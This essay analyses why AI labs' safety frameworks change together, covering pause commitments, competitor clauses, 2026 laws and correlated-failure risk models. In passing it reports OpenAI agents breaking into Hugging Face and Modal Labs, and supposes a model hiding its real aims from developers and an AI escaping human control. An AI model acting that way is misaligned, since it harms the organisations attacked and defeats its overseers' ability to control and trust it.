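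Inspectors could notice careless testing that the public can't see. METR's access to Anthropic is the closest thing the AI industry has to an INPO inspection. Labs will find it harder than nuclear operators did to open themselves to one another's experts, because they compete much more fiercely. Anthropic cut METR's November report to avoid helping its rivals, whereas nuclear operators had less to fear from sharing what they knew.

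Labs share some of the consequences of an accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, people called for ways to slow development across the whole industry, not just at OpenAI. But a lab with a good safety record might win customers from a rival that had an accident, and no law makes the labs insure one another. In this respect, the labs are more like the chemical companies after Bhopal than the nuclear operators.

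Some of the labs' promises are now backed by law, unlike those of Responsible Care. But the Californian law lets each lab set its own thresholds, much as the pollution code let each chemical company decide how much waste to cut. Because the White House accord isn't legally binding, an auditor who found a serious problem would have no regulator like the NRC to turn to.

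## Which explanation fits the AI labs

The labs' record is hard to interpret because copying one another and reacting to the same event can leave identical evidence. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who didn't understand mirrors would see a person and their reflection move together but couldn't tell which was causing the other to move.

Suppose five labs each have a score for caution, and every score rises by 10 points after a security incident. The incident may have raised each score by 10 points directly, or it may have raised each by only 5, with each lab then adding half of the average rise it saw at the other four. Both accounts settle at the same scores, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10, so measuring the scores more precisely wouldn't show which is true.

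The two explanations predict different results if one lab doesn't react. If the labs ignore one another, the other four still rise by 10. If they influence one another, the four rise by only 8, because each sees an average rise of 6 among the other labs. The most useful evidence therefore comes from events that affect a single lab, and from labs that don't change their commitments when others do.

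Manski also pointed out that members of a group may behave alike because they have similar characteristics. The labs recruit from the same small pool of researchers and build similar models, so they might often reach the same decision without influencing each other or responding to a shared event.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do make somewhat different predictions about order, timing, wording and direction.

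| Explanation | Who moves first | When others move | Wording | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Often a lab that is behind | When they see or expect a rival's move | Refers to rivals, but need not match theirs | Usually looser, unless customers or recruits reward safety |
| Imitation | A respected or successful lab | After the leader has published | Borrows the leader's structure and phrases | The same as the leader's |
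| Government pressure | The labs that most depend on the government | Around a deadline or a threat | Follows the official text | Whatever the government wants |
| Shared professional norms | Staff and outside experts, before their companies | Gradually, as ideas and people circulate | Uses the same technical terms | Whatever specialists consider good practice |
| Common outside event | Whichever lab reacts fastest | Soon after the event | Names the event in different words | The same, if labs draw the same lesson |

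Several explanations can be true of the same episode. For example, a lab might time a policy's release to meet a deadline and model its contents on other labs' policies.

### The February 2025 deadline

The February 2025 frameworks are the easiest to explain, because the companies had promised to publish them by that month's summit. That deadline accounts for the timing, whereas competition and imitation don't predict any particular date.

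The governments behind the summits set no penalty for missing the deadline, and by December 2025 at least eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework. The deadline therefore explains when companies published better than it explains whether they did.

Imitation probably shaped the contents of the frameworks, since many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, according to GovAI. But the Seoul text also specified what to include. Signatories were to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. A company could have taken its pause commitment from either source.

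### How competitor clauses spread

METR suggested a competitor clause in the 2023 post that introduced safety frameworks. The clause would let a developer continue if the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, quotes the passage in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

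Anthropic's 2024 clause included a similar duty of openness, but Google DeepMind's had none and OpenAI's set quite different conditions. If the labs had copied one another's text, the conditions should have spread along with the permission. Instead, each lab adopted the permission but chose its own conditions. This looks more like three companies with the same motive using an idea that was already in circulation.

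The pattern of adoption also points to competition. The three labs with the most explicit clauses were competing closely to build the most capable models. As many as seven of the thirteen frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined did not clearly refer to competitors' risks. If imitation had been the main cause, the smaller companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's should have copied its clause too.

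A common event may have contributed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses within three months. But Anthropic had already widened its clause in October 2024, so R1 can't explain the whole sequence.

### Why Anthropic says it dropped its pause commitment

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In its new policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, because if a careful lab paused alone, the least careful labs could take the lead.

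Anthropic's announcement gives three reasons the old policy had become unworkable: the company's tests were too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could build some of the future safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

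On this account, Anthropic was responding to competition it expected, since the policy says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". This fits the race model, in which a leader becomes less cautious as soon as it expects a rival to do the same.

Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, instead says the main reason was to fix flaws in the policy's design. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required safeguards that Karnofsky saw no way to build in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but expects risk assessments to be more honest when an unwelcome finding no longer forces a pause.

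Karnofsky also rejects a common description of the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, one lab's restraint, even if sincere, would not bring about a general pause.

### How far to trust these reasons

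People deserve some suspicion when they explain why keeping a difficult promise would have been bad for everyone. Karnofsky (2023) disclosed in *We're Not Ready* a marriage to Anthropic's president and, through it, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was also not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

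Statements made before anyone needed a justification are better evidence, but they are mixed. METR's 2023 post shows that the idea of an exception in case rivals were careless was there from the start. But when Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024, its list of changes summarised the new version as keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The summary gave no indication that the promise depended on competitors.

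Karnofsky's admission that the old policy put pressure on risk assessments is more credible than the claim that the new policy is better for the world, because the admission embarrasses Anthropic and invites questions about the company's earlier findings. GovAI accepts that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

Karnofsky wrote in February that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August are at least a partial counterexample, although the company released the model within four weeks. Anthropic later paused twice, though no promise required it to. Short pauses by a single lab were evidently more feasible than Kaplan's remark suggests. A pause lasting years might still be as damaging as Anthropic feared.

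Government pressure is a rival explanation. Anthropic published the new policy on the day the US defence secretary gave the company an ultimatum over military use, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to the Pentagon's campaign. The link is probably weak, because removing the pause commitment would not have met the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on military use. If Karnofsky's account of the timing is right, work on the policy also began long before the ultimatum. The dispute could still have affected the publication date, or made another burdensome promise harder to defend inside the company.

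GovAI and Karnofsky thought other labs might follow the retreat of 2026, though only Karnofsky hoped they would. If labs were copying each other, at least some would have followed by now. But OpenAI kept its promise to halt, and it had less need to follow because it already had a competitor clause. Meta's new framework in April covered more dangers than its old one. The retreat was therefore mainly one lab's decision, and competition explains it better than copying does.

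### When labs learn the same lesson

Some of the changes may have an innocent explanation. The labs wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing for dangerous abilities, and they may have revised them in similar ways because they found the same problems.

The evidence for this is strongest in the rules on testing. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and dropped some fixed numbers, including the share of computing power its testers had to use. It had found that particular testing methods went out of date when researchers developed new ones. Six months later, OpenAI's second framework also left the final decision to people who weigh all the evidence. Any lab whose models were improving quickly would have had trouble with fixed tests, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each have made this change without copying the other.

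Learning is a weaker explanation for the competitor clauses, because a lab doesn't need to mention its rivals to fix a bad test. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025.

The pause commitment is harder to explain, because uncertainty about a test can support either more caution or less. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't tell whether its model had crossed a biological threshold, so it switched on stronger safeguards. In February 2026, it gave the same kind of uncertainty as one reason that a pause by a single company would achieve little. The tests had not become much clearer, but the safeguards at stake were far more expensive. Anthropic may well have learned something real about evaluation, but the disadvantage of acting alone explains why that lesson led to a looser promise this time.

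A lab can sincerely learn a lesson that is also convenient for it. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it switched on its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of outside users. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it. Karnofsky says that protecting models from such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Outsiders can't tell from the text which consideration came first.

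### The statements of September 2026

The labs' leaders had several shared reasons to change their minds before 12 September. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the sequence. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, reporting that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs.

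Amodei said in the essay that he wanted to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of uncontrolled agents might do. He asked every leading lab to act as if the incident had happened to it. Altman had already called the incident the first security breach to affect him "viscerally", and had suggested that society might need time to prepare for more capable models. Both described the same event in their own words, as the common-event explanation predicts.

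The incident can't explain everything, because Anthropic had called for coordination seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed it. The debate also began before the 9 September resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hours earlier, an OpenAI vice president, Aidan Clark, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to set standards for testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that an essay Hassabis published in July had prompted those talks.

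The resignation did raise the pressure inside Anthropic. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Amodei's essay came out three days later. Shared professional norms would be expected to work this way, with staff taking a position before their employer does.

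The July petition is less clear evidence of such norms than it looks. Altman said OpenAI helped shape its language, so it was not purely an employee movement. Researchers at different companies can also agree without their companies doing so. Meta's chief scientist signed the petition, but its chief executive was not among the four leaders who endorsed slower development in September.

Musk's reply is the best evidence that one leader influenced another. He had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he endorsed Amodei's essay within about an hour. The summer's incidents alone can't explain this, because they were already weeks old. Musk may have found the essay persuasive, or he may have been willing to support a slowdown only once a leading rival had offered to join one. We can't tell which from his reply, because he gave up nothing by making it.

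Political pressure for AI safety came from legislators but not from the White House. Berkowitz reports that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A lab that only wanted to please the White House would have had little reason to call for slower development.

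Competition still affected what the leaders were willing to promise. The staff who signed the petition said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. In September, the leaders endorsed a slowdown that rivals would share. The one step Anthropic took immediately was to let in outside evaluators, which did not require it to slow development.

People at Chinese labs could read about the same incidents and the same essay, but Berkowitz found no similar change of mind there. This suggests that news of the danger was not enough by itself. The leaders of American labs also faced Congress, an election and their own alarmed employees. Competition could explain the difference too, because labs that are behind have more to gain by continuing while the leading labs slow down.

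The most likely explanation combines several causes. The incidents and the speed of AI progress had made several leaders more cautious over the summer, and the resignation and the approaching election made it harder to stay silent. Amodei's essay then led the others to speak on the same day. Without it, they might well have said similar things over the following weeks.

### What the law now fixes

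The law now limits how labs can change some of their promises. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

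| Law | In force from | What it adds | What it leaves to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A duty to publish a framework, follow it and justify changes | Where to set thresholds, how strong safeguards must be, whether to promise a pause |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same kind of framework, overseen by a new state office | Much the same, though the office can write rules |
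| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 | Much of the framework's content |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025 | For companies that sign the Code, a duty to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable | The criteria for an acceptable risk |

Under California law, a large developer can't abandon its framework, ignore it while it is in force, or change it substantially in secret, but it can still weaken the framework. A lab that wanted to remove a pause commitment would have to publish its reasons, which Anthropic did voluntarily in February 2026. Smaller changes may not trigger even this requirement, because the law doesn't define a "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

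The duty to comply also gives a lab a reason to promise less, since it can break the law by missing a target it set voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced this risk by writing separate documents for their legal obligations. A state may therefore be unable to enforce the most debated promises, which are in the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new state office can make rules without the labs' agreement (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it could eventually matter more than the framework. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). State laws may not last, however. Jones Walker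 notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only days after Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI.

The European Code comes closest to holding companies to a pause commitment, because signatories agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. The AI Act is binding, but signing the Code is only one way to show compliance with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did. All four faced the same law at the same time, so legal pressure did not lead even close competitors to make the same choice.

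These laws will make it harder to tell why labs' policies change together. Labs that must meet the same requirements and review their frameworks every year will often use similar wording, and may revise in the same months, without copying one another. Each lab will have to publish its reasons soon after a change, which will help a little.

The capability thresholds, the competitor clauses, any promise to slow down and access for embedded evaluators all remain largely voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading labs to embed outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change a company's behaviour by themselves, and that companies would also have to be required to fix the problems evaluators find.

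## When moving together raises the risk of catastrophe, and when it lowers it

The danger of labs moving together depends on how many would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. If one failure is enough, five labs that always succeed or fail together are safer than five that fail independently. If a catastrophe happens only when no lab is left to prevent it, five labs that fail together are much more dangerous. Separately, a joint retreat from safety commitments can make every lab more likely to fail.

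### Five labs, each with a 10% chance of failure

Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of a serious safety failure, such as releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. This percentage and those below are illustrations, because nobody knows the real figures.

If five labs each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one fails. The chance that all five fail is one in 100,000.

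If the failures are perfectly correlated, perhaps because all five labs rely on the same test, there is a 10% chance that every lab fails and a 90% chance that none does.

Reality is probably in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the labs face a danger that affects them all alike, and a 50% chance that each lab's success depends only on its own work. Each lab still has a 10% chance of failing, and the results are the averages of the two extreme cases.

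| How the failures are related | At least one lab fails | All five labs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Half common cause, half independent | 25% | 5% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

The average number of failures is 0.5 in every row. Correlation affects whether failures come one at a time or all at once, but not how often a given lab fails.

A small correlation removes most of the protection against joint failure. If only one danger in ten affected all the labs alike, the chance that all five fail would be 1%, a thousand times higher than if their failures were independent. The chance of at least one failure would fall only from 41% to 38%.

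Labs could have correlated failures even if they used different safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the conditions under which techniques for making AI safe might fail. Some of these conditions affect only one kind of technique. For example, one proposal is to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, which works only if it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. Other conditions could defeat several techniques at once. If a model hid its real aims from its developers, for instance, it might fool two labs that relied on different techniques.

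### Weakest-link risks and best-shot protection

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1983 why it matters whether a group depends on its worst member or its best. Brooks retells his example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the least careful inhabitant determines how safe everyone is. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

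In a best-shot problem, the greatest effort determines the result. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city with several defensive walls, where only the highest one matters.

A weakest-link risk from AI leads to catastrophe if any lab fails. If five labs each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 41% when they fail independently, and perfect correlation lowers it to 10%. Best-shot protection works if at least one lab succeeds, so it breaks down only if all five fail. Perfect correlation raises the chance of that from 0.001% to 10%.

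Loss of control is mostly a weakest-link risk. If one lab's AI escaped human control and could cause a catastrophe by itself, the other labs' caution beforehand would not have prevented it. Misuse is close to one too, because attackers can look for the least protected model, although some won't know about it or be able to switch to it.

A careful lab's defensive work is best-shot protection. When one lab helps fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people who have never used that lab's products.

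Brooks objects that the dyke example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a careful islander can build a dyke all the way around their own land. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. Each has a coast as long as two sides of the square, and their shared border is as long as one side. The careful owner can get complete protection without the neighbour's help by building three sides of dyke instead of two. If the neighbour then builds along the other coast, they will have built five sides between them, when four would have been enough if they had cooperated.

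The same is true of some dangers from AI. A bank can repair its own software and keep out many attackers, even if they use a model from a careless lab. But it is much harder for anyone to protect themselves from an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody controls, so the weakest-link description fits those dangers better than it fits hacking.

The two kinds of problem also create different incentives. In Varian's model of a weakest-link system, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party. If safety costs some parties more than others, the system tends to become less reliable as more join, because a newcomer may face the highest cost. In a best-shot system, only one party makes an effort and the others rely on it.

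*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found, as this theory predicts, that people relied on others' contributions least in the weakest-link version of the experiment and most in the best-shot version. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which large groups almost always fell to the lowest effort. Part of the reason may be that Harrison and Hirshleifer's participants chose in turn, while Van Huyck's chose without seeing one another's choices. In Varian's model, taking turns solves the problem because the first person can make a greater effort knowing that the second will see it and match it.

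A lab that announces a strong safeguard first might encourage its rivals in the same way, unless they care more about overtaking it.

Defensive work has the opposite problem, because each lab may leave it to the others. Having five labs provides best-shot protection only if at least one of them does the work.

### How much help a careful lab would have to give

Many failures could have elements of both problems. One lab's failure starts the trouble, but another lab may be able to contain it, for example by warning governments or fixing the flaw that attackers are using, unless every lab has failed.

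The table shows the chance of a catastrophe, depending on how often the remaining labs can contain a failure. Each of the five labs still has a 10% chance of failing.

| Share of failures that the remaining labs contain | Independent | Half common cause, half independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 76% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
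| All | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Independent labs are safer than perfectly correlated ones only if the other labs can contain more than about 76% of failures. If they contain half, independence doubles the risk.

The argument for having several independent labs therefore depends on how much one lab can do about another's mistake. For software flaws, a 76% containment rate may be achievable, since a repair can reach millions of computers within days. For an AI that has escaped human control, there is no experience to suggest that other labs could contain it that often. Someone who worries mainly about hacking and someone who worries mainly about loss of control could agree on how similar the labs are and still disagree about whether the similarity is dangerous.

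The table assumes that four failures at once are as easy to contain as one. This makes independence look slightly too good, though in about four-fifths of the independent cases with any failure, only one lab fails. The table also assumes that a careful lab can help only after something has gone wrong. If its example led other labs to avoid the failure, independence would be more valuable than the table shows.

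### When safeguards weaken at the same time

So far each lab's chance of failure has stayed at 10%. A joint retreat would probably raise that figure, which matters separately from any change in correlation.

| Each lab's chance of failure | At least one fails, if independent | All five fail, if independent | All five fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.00003% | 5% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
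| 20% | 67% | 0.03% | 20% |

If the labs' failures were perfectly correlated, each lab's chance of failure would have to rise from 10% to 41% before at least one failure became more likely than it was with independent labs. For weakest-link risks, labs could therefore become much more careless without becoming more dangerous as a group, provided their failures also became perfectly correlated. But the chance that all of them fail jumps from 0.001% to 10% as soon as their failures are perfectly correlated, and it rises further as the labs become less careful.

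If the labs are only partly alike, there is much less room for carelessness. In the half-and-half case, once each lab's chance of failure reaches about 18%, at least one failure is as likely as it would be with independent labs at 10%. The chance that all five fail would then be about 9%. A retreat that doubled each lab's chance of failure from 10% to 20% would make both outcomes more likely than they were with independent labs at 10%.

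Labs can also weaken their safeguards together without becoming more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose all five drop a costly safeguard in the same month but keep their own tests, staff and security systems. If each lab's chance of failure doubles to 20% and the failures stay independent, the chance of at least one failure rises from 41% to 67%. If only one lab's chance had doubled, it would have risen to 48%. This is the worst combination for a weakest-link risk, because the labs weaken their promises together but would still fail independently.

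If the labs all replaced their own tests with a single shared test of the same quality, their failures would become more correlated even though no lab had weakened a promise.

A joint move towards caution lowers weakest-link risk even if it makes the labs' failures more correlated. If five labs each cut their chance of failure from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one fails drops from 41% to 23% if their failures are independent, and to 5% if they become perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation, however, leaves a 5% chance that all five fail at once, which is negligible if failures are independent. Labs that slow down together can avoid most of that danger by continuing to test their models in different ways.

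### What a lab that differs can offer

This calculation leaves out what labs learn from one another. In practice, when one lab keeps a safeguard that the others have dropped, its rivals can see roughly what the safeguard costs and can no longer claim that it is impossible.

A demanding promise can help a lab discover this. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim of the first safety frameworks was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has said it would be unsafe to train a certain model without a particular protection will probably try hard to build that protection. The promise doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as the company would be embarrassed to fall short.

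Openness can spread in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how the company's "pretraining loss" had changed since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs rarely share such data, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures in response on 4 December. Unlike most of the labs' policy changes, this disclosure came with an explicit statement that one lab was responding to another.

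Differences in labs' safety standards also give dissatisfied employees and customers an alternative. A safety researcher who objects to one lab's decisions can join another, and a cautious bank can choose a different supplier. If all the labs had the same low standards, the researcher's only alternative would be to leave the field and the bank's would be to do without AI, so their threats to leave would put less pressure on any lab to improve.

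Regulators benefit too, because they can point to a working example, as they did when they based laws on the labs' own frameworks. More recently, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A regulator that wants the same figures from other labs can now base its request on that paper.

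These benefits are a kind of best-shot protection, because one lab can provide all of them. They would shrink gradually as labs gave up a safeguard and disappear when the last lab dropped it. The last lab to keep a safeguard therefore matters more than its market share suggests. It may also face the most pressure to drop it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that a developer who slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while the benefits go to society as a whole.

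Variety among labs is useful when some are more careful than the common standard. It is dangerous when some are less careful, because a careless lab shows its rivals that they can drop a safeguard without any visible harm and gives customers who dislike restrictions somewhere to go.

### What makes each bank safer can endanger the system

Economists have studied the dangers of similarity most closely in banking. According to Haldane and May's *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, before the 2008 financial crisis banks used complicated financial instruments that seemed to pose very little risk to each institution, but almost nobody considered how these instruments might affect the stability of the whole system.

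Wagner's *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* shows how this can happen even when banks diversify, which is normally prudent. Banks spread their money over many investments so that one bad investment can't ruin them. But if they all hold the same investments, they will tend to fail at the same time.

The model has two banks, and *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) gives formulas for it. Each bank starts with its own investment. Suppose each investment is equally likely to end up worth anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other, and a bank fails if its assets are worth less than 10. Each bank can reduce its risk of failing by swapping part of its investment for part of the other's.

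| Share of its investment each bank swaps | A given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the banks swap half their investments, they own the same things. Each fails only if the two investments are worth less than 20 in total, which has a 2% chance. Each bank is much safer than before, but a crisis in which both fail is twice as likely.

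Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a joint failure is. In this example, full diversification does more harm than good only if the failure of both banks is more than 18 times as bad as the failure of one. That could be true if the economy can cope with losing one bank but not both. Wagner concludes that when joint failures do extra harm, banks should not diversify fully, and in some cases should hardly diversify at all.

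In the middle row, the banks swap only a tenth of their investments, which almost halves each bank's risk of failure and barely raises the chance that both fail. If the same were true of labs, they could gain a lot by sharing some of their tests and incident reports without adopting identical methods.

The comparison with banks only holds if labs combine their tests rather than copy one lab's. A fully diversified bank owns a bit of everything. A lab would be doing something similar if it ran all five labs' tests on each of its models, which would make it more likely to find a danger. If all five labs used only Anthropic's tests, they would be just as similar to one another, but none would benefit from the other four labs' tests.

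Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but argue that the conclusion depends on how one measures risk. Banks and regulators often use value at risk, which estimates the loss a bank is unlikely to exceed. A bank with a 99% value at risk of $1 billion has a 1% chance of losing more than that. Cadenas and colleagues add the two banks' positions together and find that, if both banks swap the same share, the chance that their combined assets fall short is the same as if they had swapped nothing. In the earlier two-bank example, that chance is 2% either way. Value at risk can also fall when banks diversify, so a regulator who relied on it would encourage them to diversify.

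This reply is reasonable if the losses simply add up and one bank's surplus can cover the other's shortfall. It works less well for labs, because if a careful lab can contain another's failure, it matters whether any careful lab remains, and total losses don't measure that.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) considers the same conflict from the regulator's point of view. Each bank wants the mix of investments that is safest for itself, but the system may be safer if different banks hold different mixes. This difference between banks matters most when the damage grows faster than the number of bank failures. The paper suggests that regulators might encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

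For the five labs, the effect of correlation depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure did the same amount of harm, correlation would not change the average harm, because the average number of failures is always 0.5. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, so that two failures were four times as bad as one, the average harm would be 0.7 with independent labs and 2.5 with perfectly correlated ones. With a weakest-link risk, the first failure does all the damage, so it is better for failures to happen together.

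### The case for a common minimum standard

A common minimum standard makes most sense for weakest-link risks. Suppose four labs each have a 5% chance of failing and a careless fifth lab has a 30% chance. The average is 10%, but if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one lab fails is 43%. Cutting the four careful labs' chances to 1% each would lower that to 33%. A rule that instead brought only the careless lab down to 5% would lower it to 23%.

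A careless lab may not improve without a rule, because much of the harm from its failure would fall on others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so companies will tend to take less care than they should. A compulsory scheme might therefore make the companies more profitable and everyone else safer, if it prevented an accident that destroyed public trust in AI the way Three Mile Island destroyed trust in nuclear power.

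Varian gives a further reason for setting a standard instead of relying on companies to pay for the harm they cause. In a weakest-link system, every party has to be careful, but if one company had to compensate another for every failure, the second would lose its reason to take care. A better rule is for a court to define an adequate level of care and make a company pay only if it fell below that level. Knowing what level to aim for also helps companies avoid a situation where each does little because it expects little from the others.

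Anthropic favours a common standard in its own policy. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. It wants countries to use similar standards of evidence, so that developers don't gain by working wherever the rules are weakest. It also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. This is sensible for a small company with a weak model, but exempting a small company with a highly capable model could create the weakest link that the standard was meant to remove.

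### How a common rule can be wrong for everyone

A mistake in a common rule affects every lab that relies on it. Suppose a new rule reduces each of five labs' chance of an independent failure from 10% to 2%, but has a 5% chance of missing some danger completely, in which case all five fail. The chance of at least one failure falls from 41% to 14%, while the chance that all five fail rises from 0.001% to 5%. The rule is a large improvement if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, but it makes the world less safe if careful labs could have contained nearly every failure.

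California's law shows how quickly a rule can become less suitable. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later changes such as reinforcement learning. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below this threshold among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Orrick expected more models to cross the threshold as computing improved.

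But in December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because developers outside those clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. The threshold may still cover those models, but the amount of computing is a poorer guide to a model's abilities than many had assumed. If every government used the same threshold, they would all overlook the same models.

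Limits that labs agree on among themselves can have the same weakness. Pachocki suggested basing such "common limits" on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss has drawbacks. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a model could become much better at hacking without its loss changing. Labs that relied only on this measure would all miss the improvement, so the other measurements in Pachocki's proposal are important.

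A rule can avoid part of this problem by specifying the result but not the method. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mostly do this. One is that a developer should make a strong argument that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. One lab might rely mainly on filters and another on checking who its customers are, so an attacker who got past one lab's protections might not get past the other's.

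Someone still has to decide whether each argument is strong enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Labs that judge their own arguments may therefore apply different standards, even if they have nominally agreed on one. If a single body judges all the arguments, the labs' methods can differ, but an error by that body could lead it to wrongly approve every lab. Using several independent evaluators would reduce this danger, provided that a lab couldn't choose the most lenient.

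The United States may end up with both separate auditors and a single oversight board. The White House accord includes auditors, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Separate auditors are less likely than a single board to make the same mistake about every company, but a board could more easily notice if one company's auditor was asking for less than the others.

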